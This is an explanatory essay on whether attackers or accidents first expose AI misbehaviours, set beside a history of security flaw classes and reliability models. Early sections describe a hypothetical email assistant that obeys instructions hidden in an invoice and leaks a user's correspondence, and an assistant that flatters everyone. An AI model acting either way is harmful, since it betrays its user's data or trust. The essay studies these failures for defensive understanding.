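# Which AI misbehaviours attackers will find before accidents reveal them

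## What it means for a failure to be found by attack or by accident

People find an AI system's failures either by accident, during ordinary use, or by attack, when someone deliberately makes the system fail. Computer security has decades of experience with both, while language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a much shorter record. Many of the failures that worry researchers are failures of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. It is often unclear in advance whether an accident or an attack will expose such a failure first. The order matters a good deal because an accident can serve as a warning, while an attack may go unnoticed until it has done damage.

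### How a language model comes to answer and act

Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this training works. In pre-training, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better next time. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no settled way of dealing with people. In post-training, developers give it one by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the answers that human raters prefer and penalising the ones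 they dislike.

No step in this process produces a list of what the model will do. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so they learn about behaviour mostly by running the model and watching. One run may not be enough, since the same input can produce different answers on different runs.

The text that a model receives is its prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: OpenAI, the developer who built the product, the user, the model, or a tool. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a web browser or a mail client. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, and it works in a loop. The model writes a message to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again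 on the longer conversation, until it produces a message that ends its turn.

The contents of a web page or an email enter the same conversation as the user's request. The application labels them as tool output, so a stranger's email does not arrive marked as the user's words. But the label is only more input to the model. Training has to teach the model to treat the labelled text differently, and may not do so reliably.

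### Misbehaviour, and when it is a failure of alignment

A misbehaviour is conduct by an AI system that its developer or its legitimate user did not want and would object to. *Unwanted* is a better test than *unexpected*, because a developer can foresee a misbehaviour and still not want it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a proposal for reporting such problems, instead defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

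Two hypothetical assistants illustrate the difference. The first flatters everyone. It calls a woman's plan for a bakery inspired, although the street already has two, and it tells a student that the argument in a muddled essay is beautifully clear. The second assistant manages a user's email and can send messages. It is asked only to summarise an invoice from a stranger, but the small print contains an instruction to send the user's recent correspondence to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a model reads and the model obeys them as if they came from its user.

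A failure counts as an alignment failure only if the model itself acted against the intent of its developer or its legitimate user. If a thief uses a stolen password to read a customer's old conversations, or a server bug shows one customer's chats to another, that is a serious security failure, but the model did not misbehave.

Both invented assistants meet that test, and some developers have written down what they intend. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, says the model should treat instructions inside a shared email as information, not commands. It also says the model should avoid being sycophantic, the usual word for this kind of flattery. OpenAI gives tool output and quoted text no authority by default. Its category of "misaligned goals" includes both a model misled by instructions on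 a website and a model that misunderstands its task. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

When a developer and a user want different things, a model can annoy the user without misbehaving. For example, an airline may tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, and the assistant may then refuse to give a passenger a forecast. Askell and colleagues want the model to follow such an instruction, since a business can have an ordinary reason for it.

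Some researchers define misalignment more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, sorts risks partly by who has bad intent. In *misuse*, a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A *mistake* is harm that the system causes without knowing it would. "Knowingly" is defined broadly enough to include a bias that the model absorbed in training, so the flatterer probably falls under misalignment. The email assistant is harder to place. A jailbreak, a user's input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, would be misuse.

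That scheme works well for choosing defences but less well for studying discovery, because someone who stumbles on a failure can rarely tell what the model "knew". The developer's intent is easier to check. Under the wider test, a jailbreak is an alignment failure because the model did something its developer had trained it to refuse, even though the user got exactly what he asked for.

Plain errors are hard to classify under either scheme. If a model interprets a medical question correctly but gets the dose wrong, it had the right objective and failed to meet it, which OpenAI calls an execution error. If it confidently states a dose with no basis for it, the case looks more like an alignment failure, though reasonable people will disagree about which category it belongs in.

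### Triggers, rates and classes

The trigger is the input or situation that sets a failure off. For the flatterer, it can be almost any request for an opinion. For the email assistant, it is a message containing an instruction that the model follows. A natural occurrence is a failure in ordinary use that nobody tried to cause, and deliberate search is any attempt to make a system fail. The email assistant could also fail naturally. For example, a newsletter might ask readers to forward it to three colleagues, and the assistant might do so, which would embarrass and perhaps puzzle the user.

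The natural rate is the chance that one ordinary use sets the failure off. The same flaw can have very different natural rates, depending on the inputs people give the system. For example, in 1994 the public learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got division wrong. Intel estimated that an average user would meet an error about once in 27,000 years, while IBM thought it could be as often as once every 24 days, roughly 400,000 times as often. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reported an independent study by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt. He put the rate at one in 40 billion for operations on perfectly random numbers and at one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications.

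The Pentium's fault was also a single instance, because it was a defect in one company's design. A vulnerability class is a kind of flaw that recurs across many products and has one underlying cause. Obeying text found in the material one reads is a class, because any assistant that reads strangers' text could have this weakness. A developer who blocks the one sentence in the invoice has fixed an instance but not the class. First discoveries matter most when they reveal a class, because everybody else then knows where to look.

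### Who does the finding

Ordinary users want a recipe, working code or a summary of an invoice. They meet a failure only if their own use happens to contain its trigger, and they notice it only if it leaves a sign. The bakery owner cannot know that the assistant praised a dozen worse plans that afternoon. This is a silent failure, meaning one that leaves no sign the people affected would notice.

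Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some unforeseen failures arise only once models meet the full range of real use. In the method she describes, AI models study how users respond to spot and diagnose what went wrong. This work is organised, but it isn't deliberate search, because it helps the developer notice failures that occur naturally rather than provoking them.

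When researchers or hired testers provoke failures on the defender's behalf, the practice is called red teaming. The argument for it is that if the testers cannot cause harm with a system, an outsider cannot either. Shah and colleagues call this argument naive as it stands, because a real adversary may put in far more effort. They would compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version to attack. They would also keep the testers separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

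An attacker searches for failures in order to profit from them or do harm. Attackers and researchers may use the same techniques, but a researcher usually tells the developer or publishes, while an attacker has strong reason to keep quiet because the developer may soon fix a failure it knows about. A researcher's discovery of a flaw is good evidence that an attacker could find it, but rather weak evidence about whether one already has.

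### Happening, being understood, becoming public

The date a failure "was discovered" can refer to at least three events: when the failure happened, when somebody understood it, or when the public learned of it.

The Pentium's division fault occurred, was found and became public at different times. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an engineering study of the chip, Intel released the processor in 1993, so customers' machines were presumably getting divisions wrong from about then. Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the circuit. In October a number theory professor named Nicely noticed bad results in his work on prime numbers and traced them to the chip. When he called Intel's support line, it brushed him off, so he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. A trade journal ran the story on 7 November and CNN followed on the 22nd.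 By 19 December Intel had agreed to replace every faulty chip.

Deliberate search therefore found the flaw about five months before accident did, but the public learned of it through the accident, so dating the discovery from newspaper reports would credit the wrong finder. Understanding the flaw took longer. Intel blamed a script error that had dropped five entries from a lookup table. The 2024 study, which read the table off the silicon under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect, and traced the omissions to a mathematical mistake.

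Users can also encounter a failure every day without getting closer to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case. After the launch of the model GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger jump. The first clue to the cause came only then, when an internal analysis found that the word was especially common in conversations where the user had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Flattery would be much harder for users to notice than an odd word.

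Attackers produce the opposite pattern, where somebody understands the failure but the public doesn't hear about it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who examined data from 11 million computers and identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks ran for 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest ran for 30 months. These figures cover only flaws that eventually became public, so they leave out any that attackers have kept secret.

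Records of software flaws often don't distinguish these events well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date public disclosure for 98% of them but discovery for only 9.6%. Nearly all of those discovery dates came from one software distributor, Red Hat, and recorded when Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than a thousand of the exploitation dates fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a backlog, so the attacks began earlier, often by years. Claims about who found a flaw first, in security or in AI, deserve suspicion when they rest on the announcement date.

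### Why it matters who comes first

Engineers have long distinguished accidental failures from deliberate attacks. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, borrows a phrase that Anderson coined with Roger Needham. A reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where errors occur at random, and a secure one has to work on "Satan's computer", where an attacker causes them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction using a message from Alice to Bob. Random noise on the line might corrupt any of its letters, whereas someone tampering with the line would change only the account number.

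The same flaw can thus do very different damage depending on who triggers it. Accidents happen at arbitrary times to arbitrary people, so most do little harm, as when the email assistant forwards a newsletter. An attacker can target the finance director in the week of a merger and ask for the correspondence. He can also try again. If his sentence works on only one email in ten and the attempts are independent, ten emails give him about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. He can then use the same sentence against everyone else who has the same assistant.

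Being able to choose the input matters even more when a failure is very rare in ordinary use. The Pentium bug was at worst a nuisance to most people. Cryptographers later showed that if a chip multiplies even one pair of numbers wrongly, an attacker can use the fault to recover a secret key, in some cases with a single well-chosen message. An attacker who knows the pair can supply it at will, even though a user might never hit it by chance.

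Accidents are not always mild. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. Flattery does little harm in any one conversation but could do a lot across many millions of them. Attackers also won't bother with every failure they could find. An attacker can get somebody's correspondence from the email assistant, but it is hard to see what he would gain from an assistant that already praises everyone.

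## How classes of security flaw were first found

Several classes of software and hardware flaw are old and well documented enough that we can tell who first came across them. Three dates matter for each: when somebody saw the first sign of trouble, when somebody understood that an attacker could use it, and when an attack followed. These dates can be months or decades apart. The cases below are all famous, so they can show the different ways flaws are discovered, but not how common each way is. A flaw usually becomes famous because an attack did great damage or relied on a clever idea, and few people write the history of an ordinary flaw that a user reported and a programmer fixed the same week.

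### Buffer overflows

Programmers often set aside a fixed stretch of memory, called a buffer, to hold a program's input, assuming the input will fit. If the program doesn't check the length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. Usually the program then crashes. But if that memory holds the address of the instruction the program will run next, whoever wrote the input can choose what runs.

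*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described two operating systems that failed to check the memory addresses a user supplied. On one, a user could read data he had no right to see, or crash the machine. On the other, he could overwrite part of the system with his own code and "seize control of the machine". *Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010), a timeline of the subject, lists this as the first documented attack of its kind.

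Programmers at Bell Labs, where Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie created the Unix operating system, knew that very long input could crash programs but did not treat this as a security problem. Ritchie once fed a line of about 2,000 characters to every program in the directory of standard commands, and many crashed. His colleague Douglas McIlroy has described the experiment at least three times on a mailing list for Unix history. In one account, quoted by McVoy (2022) in *Has this been discussed on-list?*, nobody was surprised or set about fixing the programs. McIlroy (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, explains that the programmers thought no person would ever type a line that long, and saw a crash as just an ungraceful way to refuse it. The idea that an attacker might turn an ordinary bug into a security hole "was not a commonplace back then", as McIlroy (2014) wrote in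 *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'*. He was recalling the experiment decades later and dates it only to some years before an academic paper of 1990, but his accounts agree on the main points.

McIlroy also recalls that programmers gradually fixed overflows that caused crashes in ordinary use. These crashes became a nuisance when programs began to generate input for other programs, because the generated lines could be much longer than anything a person would type. Ordinary use therefore revealed some overflows, but only those that ordinary input could trigger.

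Other buffer overflows went unnoticed. One was in an early version of *su*, the Unix program that gives a user full control of the machine. According to HackingPassion's *unix v4 1973 buffer overflow history*, someone found a tape of the 1973 system in a storage room at the University of Utah in July 2025, and researchers found the overflow when they got the system running and started reading its source code.

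The first famous attack came on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. One way it got into machines was through an overflow in *fingerd*, a service that reported who was using a computer. Meer reproduces an email in which Morris explained how he thought of this. He had heard people worry that an overflow could change the next variable in memory, for example one recording whether a user had permission to do something. While reading the source code of *fingerd*, he thought of using an overflow to insert code and make the program run it. This was much the same idea that the Air Force report had set out sixteen years earlier, and Morris doesn't mention any crash that led him to it.

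An accident did start the next search, which *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes. One of the three researchers was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night, and the rain added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. The three then wrote a program called *fuzz* to produce streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix. Between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the system. The programs that failed included the most popular text editors, and a version of Unix that IBM had tested commercially was about as fragile as the rest.

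McIlroy says the programmers at Bell Labs greeted the paper with "So what else is new?" But the paper's link to security was new. Miller and colleagues pointed out that one of their crashes came from the same programming practice that had let the worm into *fingerd*, and they warned that other bugs on their list might also be security holes. Ritchie's test had produced the same kind of result, but before the worm showed publicly that the bug behind such a crash could let an attacker in.

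### Format strings

To print a message in the programming language C, a programmer supplies a template, called a format string, with markers showing where to insert a number or a word. If the programmer carelessly passes the user's own text as the template, the printing function acts on any markers the user typed. Most markers read from memory, and one writes to it.

The first known sign of trouble is in the same fuzz study. One random string crashed *csh*, a program that reads and carries out a user's typed commands. The string happened to be an instruction to repeat an earlier command that didn't exist. *Csh* put the string into an error message, and the printing function treated part of it as a marker for a number and tried to read one that *csh* hadn't supplied. Miller and colleagues worked this out, wrote a second string by hand that made most versions of *csh* print blank spaces almost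 without end, and recommended a simpler printing routine that would have prevented both problems. They thought the error was perhaps one of the most interesting they had found, and filed it under "interaction effects".

In 1989 three people understood exactly why the program crashed, but their paper discusses the mistake only as a source of crashes and hangs. Nobody publicly described it as a way to take over a program for another ten years. *FormatGuard* (Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, 2001), a paper on a defence against such attacks, credits the first known discovery to Tymm Twillman, who was auditing the source code of ProFTPD, a program for serving files over the internet. Twillman told its maintainers in early September 1999, then published a working attack, *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*, on the Bugtraq mailing list on 20 September and urged users to install the corrected version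 expected that day.

People took months to learn the wider lesson. Cowan and colleagues report that others wrote attacks of the same kind but did not release them immediately. In June 2000 an attack on WU-FTPD, a widely used file server, became public. Rosenkraenzer (2000), replying on Bugtraq with a proposed fix, quoted the comment at the top of the attack program. The comment is dated 15 October 1999 and describes the program as a very private version, not for distribution. If that date is genuine, somebody had a working attack about eight months before most defenders had heard of the problem, though the comment doesn't show whether the program's owner used it.

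On 15 September 2000, Houle (2000), in *CERT IN-2000-10*, circulated a warning from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that tracks internet attacks. The warning, *Widespread Exploitation of rpc.statd and wu-ftpd Vulnerabilities*, describes widespread, automated attacks on WU-FTPD and on a Linux service called rpc.statd, both of which had format-string flaws. In January 2001, CERT/CC's *Widespread Compromises via "ramen" Toolkit* reported a self-spreading set of attack tools that used the WU-FTPD flaw as one way to break into computers.

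People had been running the vulnerable programs for years. scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, a survey from the hacker group TESO, gives the age of the flaw as more than six years in WU-FTPD and more than eight in a remote-login service for one brand of Unix. (It also says that the class became public in June 1999, three months before Twillman's post. That may be a slip, or it may refer to an earlier find that has since dropped out of the record.)

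Ordinary use did not reveal the flaw because it rarely triggered it. In *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities*, Shankar and colleagues (2001) observe that many of the mistakes were in error-reporting code, which rarely runs. They write that a security auditor cares most about the paths through a program that are "never followed in ordinary operation". Even when a user reached one of those paths, nothing odd would happen unless the user's text contained a percent sign followed by certain characters.

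### Rowhammer

Computer memory consists of rows of cells, each storing one bit as a small electric charge that the machine refreshes about every 64 milliseconds. As manufacturers made the cells smaller and packed them closer together, each access to a row began to disturb neighbouring rows slightly. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in an adjacent row can flip, even when that row belongs to a different program.

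Mutlu, whose research group published the first detailed study of the flaw, writes in *Retrospective* (2023) that the industry knew about it by 2012. It is less clear how the manufacturers found it. They may have seen failures in customers' machines or caught it in their own tests.

*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the 2014 study, in which the group tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014. They found the errors in 110, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The oldest faulty module dated from 2010. A bit could flip after as few as 139,000 activations of a nearby row, but the researchers saw no errors when they left more than 500 nanoseconds between activations.

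Normal programs have little reason to read the same item from main memory repeatedly, because the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast store called a cache. The researchers had to write a program that deliberately emptied the cache. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) mention reports that some innocent software can also cause the errors, but they could not verify those reports. They were writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Factory testing might not help much in finding the errors either, since Kim and colleagues estimate that a test able to reveal all of them could take days or weeks.

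The 2014 paper said that a malicious program could probably use the errors to hijack a computer. The researchers left that work to others because they mainly wanted to understand and prevent the fault, as Mutlu and Kim recall in *RowHammer* (2019). One conference rejected the paper in 2013, and two of the six reviewers at the conference that accepted it voted against it. Even after it appeared, most people went on treating rowhammer as a reliability problem, according to the Black Hat abstract for *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* (2015). The abstract suggests this was because the flips depended partly on chance, which made an attack seem impractical.

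Seaborn and Dullien published two working attacks in March 2015. In one, a program escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep untrusted code away from the rest of the machine. In the other, an ordinary program on Linux gained access to all the computer's memory. They had seen bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested.

Chance was a weak defence because the errors repeat. Kim and colleagues had found that more than 70% of the faulty cells failed in all ten test runs, so an attacker can search for a bit that would be useful to flip and return to it later. The idea of exploiting memory errors was not new. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper that showed how random memory errors could let a program escape the limits Java places on it. They suspect that manufacturers had treated rowhammer only as a reliability problem, and that more public discussion would have exposed the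 danger sooner.

One of their side experiments shows why the two points of view lead to different fixes. On one laptop they could flip a bit in less than five minutes. They then installed the manufacturer's latest update, which probably made the machine refresh its memory more often. For a while they thought this had fixed the problem, but the flips came back after almost 40 minutes. Someone worried about accidental errors might be satisfied with that improvement, but an attacker only has to run the program for longer.

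Rowhammer has persisted despite several fixes. Mutlu and Kim survey dozens of later attacks, all demonstrated by researchers, including some on phones and rented cloud servers. Manufacturers announced that a newer generation of memory was free of the problem, but in 2020 Mutlu and others showed that it was still vulnerable.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In the 1990s many programmers built each query by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. SQL uses the apostrophe as its quotation mark, so when a visitor entered the name O'Brien, the quotation ended after the O. The database then processed the rest of the name as part of the command, and the visitor got an error message. Programmers could fix this easily once they knew the cause. Nobody seems to have recorded when a visitor first reported the error.

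The first well-known account of the attack appeared in December 1998, when the security researcher Jeff Forristal, writing as Rain Forest Puppy, described it in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. A visitor could end the quotation early by accident, but could also do it on purpose and add commands. Forristal wrote that he had told Microsoft and that the company did not consider it a problem. Within a few years people were using the method against real businesses. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the clothing company Guess, after a visitor obtained customers' credit card numbers from its website in February 2002.

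The survey by scut treats format strings as an example of a "channeling problem", in which data and commands travel together and only special characters tell them apart. SQL injection and prompt injection have the same structure, although a language model has no fixed list of special characters for a programmer to filter out.

### Flaws that gave users nothing to notice

O'Brien got an error message, but some flaws produce no symptom a user could report, because the machine gives the right answer every time.

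Paul Kocher, a cryptography consultant, described one such class in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996). A computer that encrypts or signs a message does arithmetic with a secret key, and the arithmetic takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. Someone who times enough of these operations can work out the key. The messages still arrive intact and the signatures are valid, so a bank's customer would have no reason to complain about a delay of a fraction of a millisecond, and would be unlikely to suspect a problem with the key even if he noticed it. In 1998 Jean-François Dhem and colleagues used the method to recover a key from a smart card, and in 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh of Stanford University recovered a web server's key across a local network.

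Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, are related flaws in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the abandoned work leaves traces in the cache that another program can detect by timing its own reads. An attacker can use these traces to learn secrets from memory that should be off limits. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip companies in June 2017, and other teams, one of which included Kocher, found them independently. The researchers believed that Meltdown could affect nearly every Intel processor since 1995. In more than twenty years of use on an enormous number of machines, no complaint had led anyone to the flaw.

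A third case is a flaw that somebody has to plant. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated the security of Multics, a time-sharing operating system, for the US Air Force. They pointed out that an attacker could tamper with its compiler so that it inserted a trap door, a secret way in, whenever it translated the system. The compiler could also pass the tampering on whenever it translated a new copy of itself. The attacker could then remove every trace of the tampering from the source code, and the trap door would survive.

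Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, built a compiler that secretly added a trap door to the Unix login program, and described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer trace. Ordinary use would be very unlikely to expose the trap door, because it opens only for someone who knows a secret password. Attackers eventually used a simpler version of the technique. In 2009 antivirus companies found a virus called Induc, which altered a developer's copy of the Delphi programming tools so that every program the developer compiled carried the virus.

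An accident can expose a silent flaw. According to a history by the US National Security Agency, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed in 1943 that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped whenever an encryption machine took a step. The message could be read from those jumps. Nobody had been looking for the leak, but seeing it required an oscilloscope, and the people sending messages on such machines would not have noticed it.

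### Who came first

The table gives the earliest recorded dates for each class. The last column describes whoever first recognised the danger, who was often not the person who first saw the symptom.

| Class | First sign of trouble | First recognised as an attack | First known attack or demonstration | Who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Crashes on long input, common in early Unix | 1972 | Morris worm, 1988 | Author of a US Air Force study |
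| Format string | Crash during random testing, 1989 | September 1999 | Published attack, September 1999; widespread attacks by September 2000 | Auditor reading source code |
| Rowhammer | Known in the industry by 2012 | 2014 | Demonstration, March 2015 | University and Intel researchers |
| SQL injection | Errors on names with apostrophes, undated | December 1998 | Attacks on businesses by 2002 | Security researcher |
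| Timing attack | None that users would notice | 1996 | Key recovered from a smart card, 1998; over a network, 2003 | Cryptography consultant |
| Spectre and Meltdown | None that users would notice | 2017 | Demonstrations, published January 2018 | Google and university researchers |
| Compiler trap door | None that users would notice | 1974 | Thompson's version, described in 1984; Induc virus, 2009 | US Air Force evaluators |

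In each of the first four rows, people knew of a fault and treated it as a matter of reliability until someone with a different interest looked at it again. SQL injection fits a simple sequence in which an accident reveals the symptom and a searcher later works out what it means. The other three fit that sequence less well. The Air Force study had explained the danger of overflows before most of the crashes that Unix programmers dismissed. Line noise inspired the fuzz study, but the *csh* crash came from random testing, which is a form of deliberate search. Manufacturers may have found rowhammer on a test bench.

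Those replies were sensible as answers to how often a fault would trouble ordinary users. Ritchie's colleagues were right that nobody would type a 2,000-character line, and rowhammer's bit flips do depend partly on chance. But an attacker wants to know whether he can cause the fault himself and what he would gain, and a low natural rate has little bearing on either. The *csh* crash shows that even a complete explanation of a fault may not be enough to reveal the danger. Miller and colleagues traced the crash to the exact mistake with the worm fresh in mind, but they linked the worm to overflows, which people already knew to be dangerous, rather than to this mistake.

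Nearly everyone in the last column was a researcher, a consultant or an official evaluator. Morris comes closest to being an attacker, and he recognised the danger of overflows long after the Air Force did. This could mean that criminals seldom find new classes of flaw, plausibly because a criminal who can still get in through thousands of uncorrected overflows has little need to invent the format-string attack. Attackers do find individual flaws before anyone else, as the eighteen in Bilge and Dumitraş's study show, but finding a new class takes more thought and may not pay any better.

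But the record would look much the same if criminals and spies had often been first, because attackers, unlike researchers, don't publish what they find. The private WU-FTPD program is known only because someone eventually released it, and the National Security Agency declassified its story of the oscilloscope more than sixty years after the event. An attack that uses Spectre or Meltdown would probably leave no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. The public record is also patchy. Meer complains of poor record keeping and careless attribution among security researchers, and says that his own timeline relies almost entirely on sources in English. The dates in the table are therefore the latest possible for each event, and some events may have happened much earlier.

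The evidence is firmer on why certain flaws lasted so long. McIlroy recalled that programmers fixed the overflows that "actually happened". Complaints led them to fix faults that users met often, while faults that needed very odd input remained, sometimes for decades. By the time anyone went looking, the overflows left in old, heavily used programs were mostly ones that ordinary use had not revealed. Reliability engineers have mathematical models of this process, in which the faults that occur most often in normal use tend to disappear first and each further one takes longer to turn up.

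## A simple model of when searching beats waiting

Much of the evidence on how often individual faults occur comes from IBM, where Adams (1984) studied bugs in the company's mainframe operating systems. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software, because IBM charged them by machine use. Most bug records don't show how long the software had run before a fault appeared.

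The faults differed enormously in how often they caused failures. Adams observed that a small proportion of them caused most of the failures in operation, according to *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost never show up on a single machine, but it would show up about once a year across 5,000 machines.

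### Why reliability improves so slowly

Suppose testers run a program on random inputs, and programmers fix each bug as soon as it causes a failure. The testers find the common bugs first. In an example from Ross Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), after about ten minutes they find a bug that strikes every ten minutes, and after half an hour, with some luck, they find one that strikes every 42 minutes. After a million hours they should have found most of the bugs that strike more often than once in a million hours, but most of the rarer ones will remain.

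If a bug causes *E* failures an hour on average, the chance that it survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−*Et*), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying this chance by *E* gives the bug's expected contribution to the program's failure rate after testing, *E* × e^(−*Et*). The contribution is small for a frequent bug, which the testers have almost certainly removed, and for a very rare one, which hardly ever causes a failure. It is largest for a bug that causes a failure about once in *t* hours. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculates this maximum as 1/(e*t*), or about 0.37/*t*. Adding up the maximum for every bug gives an upper limit on the whole program's expected failure rate, without requiring anyone to know how rare each bug is.

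Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), go further and argue that the failure rate of a large system will be close to *K*/*t* over a wide range of testing times, where *K* is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. This holds if there are as many bugs that strike once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing then removes another batch of the same size and cuts the failure rate to a tenth, but a large program always has more bugs that are slightly too rare for the testing so far to have found. A program with only one bug becomes reliable much faster, because the chance that the bug survives falls exponentially.

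*K*/*t* is only an approximation. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report that Mullen later fitted the IBM data better with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Real programs can also improve more slowly than *K*/*t* predicts for a time. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

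Some evidence suggests that security flaws behave similarly. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases. Rescorla concluded that finding flaws uses up the supply very slowly. After allowing for possible bias in the data, people might even have been finding them at a constant rate.

### Why the attacker needs less time than the defender

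Anderson asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. Under the model's assumptions, publishing it helps both equally. But he uses an extreme example to show that a program with a great many rare bugs still favours the attacker.

A system has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours, so an attacker who tests at random can expect to find one in about that time. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, which is a thousandth of the total. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is therefore about 0.1%. (Anderson doesn't give these last two figures, and says only that the defender has "very little chance" of finding that bug in time.)

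Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an earlier version, in which Paddy of the Irish Republican Army has 1,000 hours a year to break into a British Army computer and Brian has ten million to protect it. Anderson writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found the one Paddy found. This looks like a slip, since his assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is worse for Brian.

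Brian would do much better if one remedy could fix many bugs. Anderson suggests that a new compiler might remove all the stack overflows, a common kind of buffer overflow, and that these could be half of the dangerous bugs. If a single remedy fixed all million bugs, Brian could remove them all after finding any one, and with his resources he would probably find one within hours. The attacker's advantage in the example therefore depends on the defender having to fix each bug separately.

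The model also has both Paddy and Brian try inputs at random, whereas a real attacker can concentrate on inputs that testers neglected. Bishop's paper shows how much this could matter in a very small program with two branches of equal length, where 99% of the test runs went down one branch and 1% down the other. If users later divide evenly between the branches, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 17 times its original level. By the same formula, an attacker who sent every input down the neglected branch would raise it to about 34 times its original level.

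### Comparing a search with an accident

Anderson's model compares two people who are both searching. A comparison between searching and ordinary use must also account for how many people use the system and whether they notice its failures. The inequality below is an illustration, not an established result, and its numbers are invented.

Take one misbehaviour in one widely used model. Let *p* be its natural rate and *N* the number of uses a day, so that it happens *Np* times a day. Let *r* be the chance that somebody recognises an occurrence as a failure and reports it. Ordinary use then produces *Npr* reports a day on average. Meanwhile people make *S* deliberate attempts a day to cause the misbehaviour, without yet knowing what triggers it, and each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding. They succeed *Sq* times a day on average. Search is more likely to come first when *Sq* is greater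 than *Npr*, or in other words when

*q*/*p* > *Nr*/*S*

The left side is how many times as likely a deliberate attempt is to cause the failure as an ordinary use. The right side is the number of ordinary uses, multiplied by the chance that someone would notice and report a failure, divided by the number of attempts.

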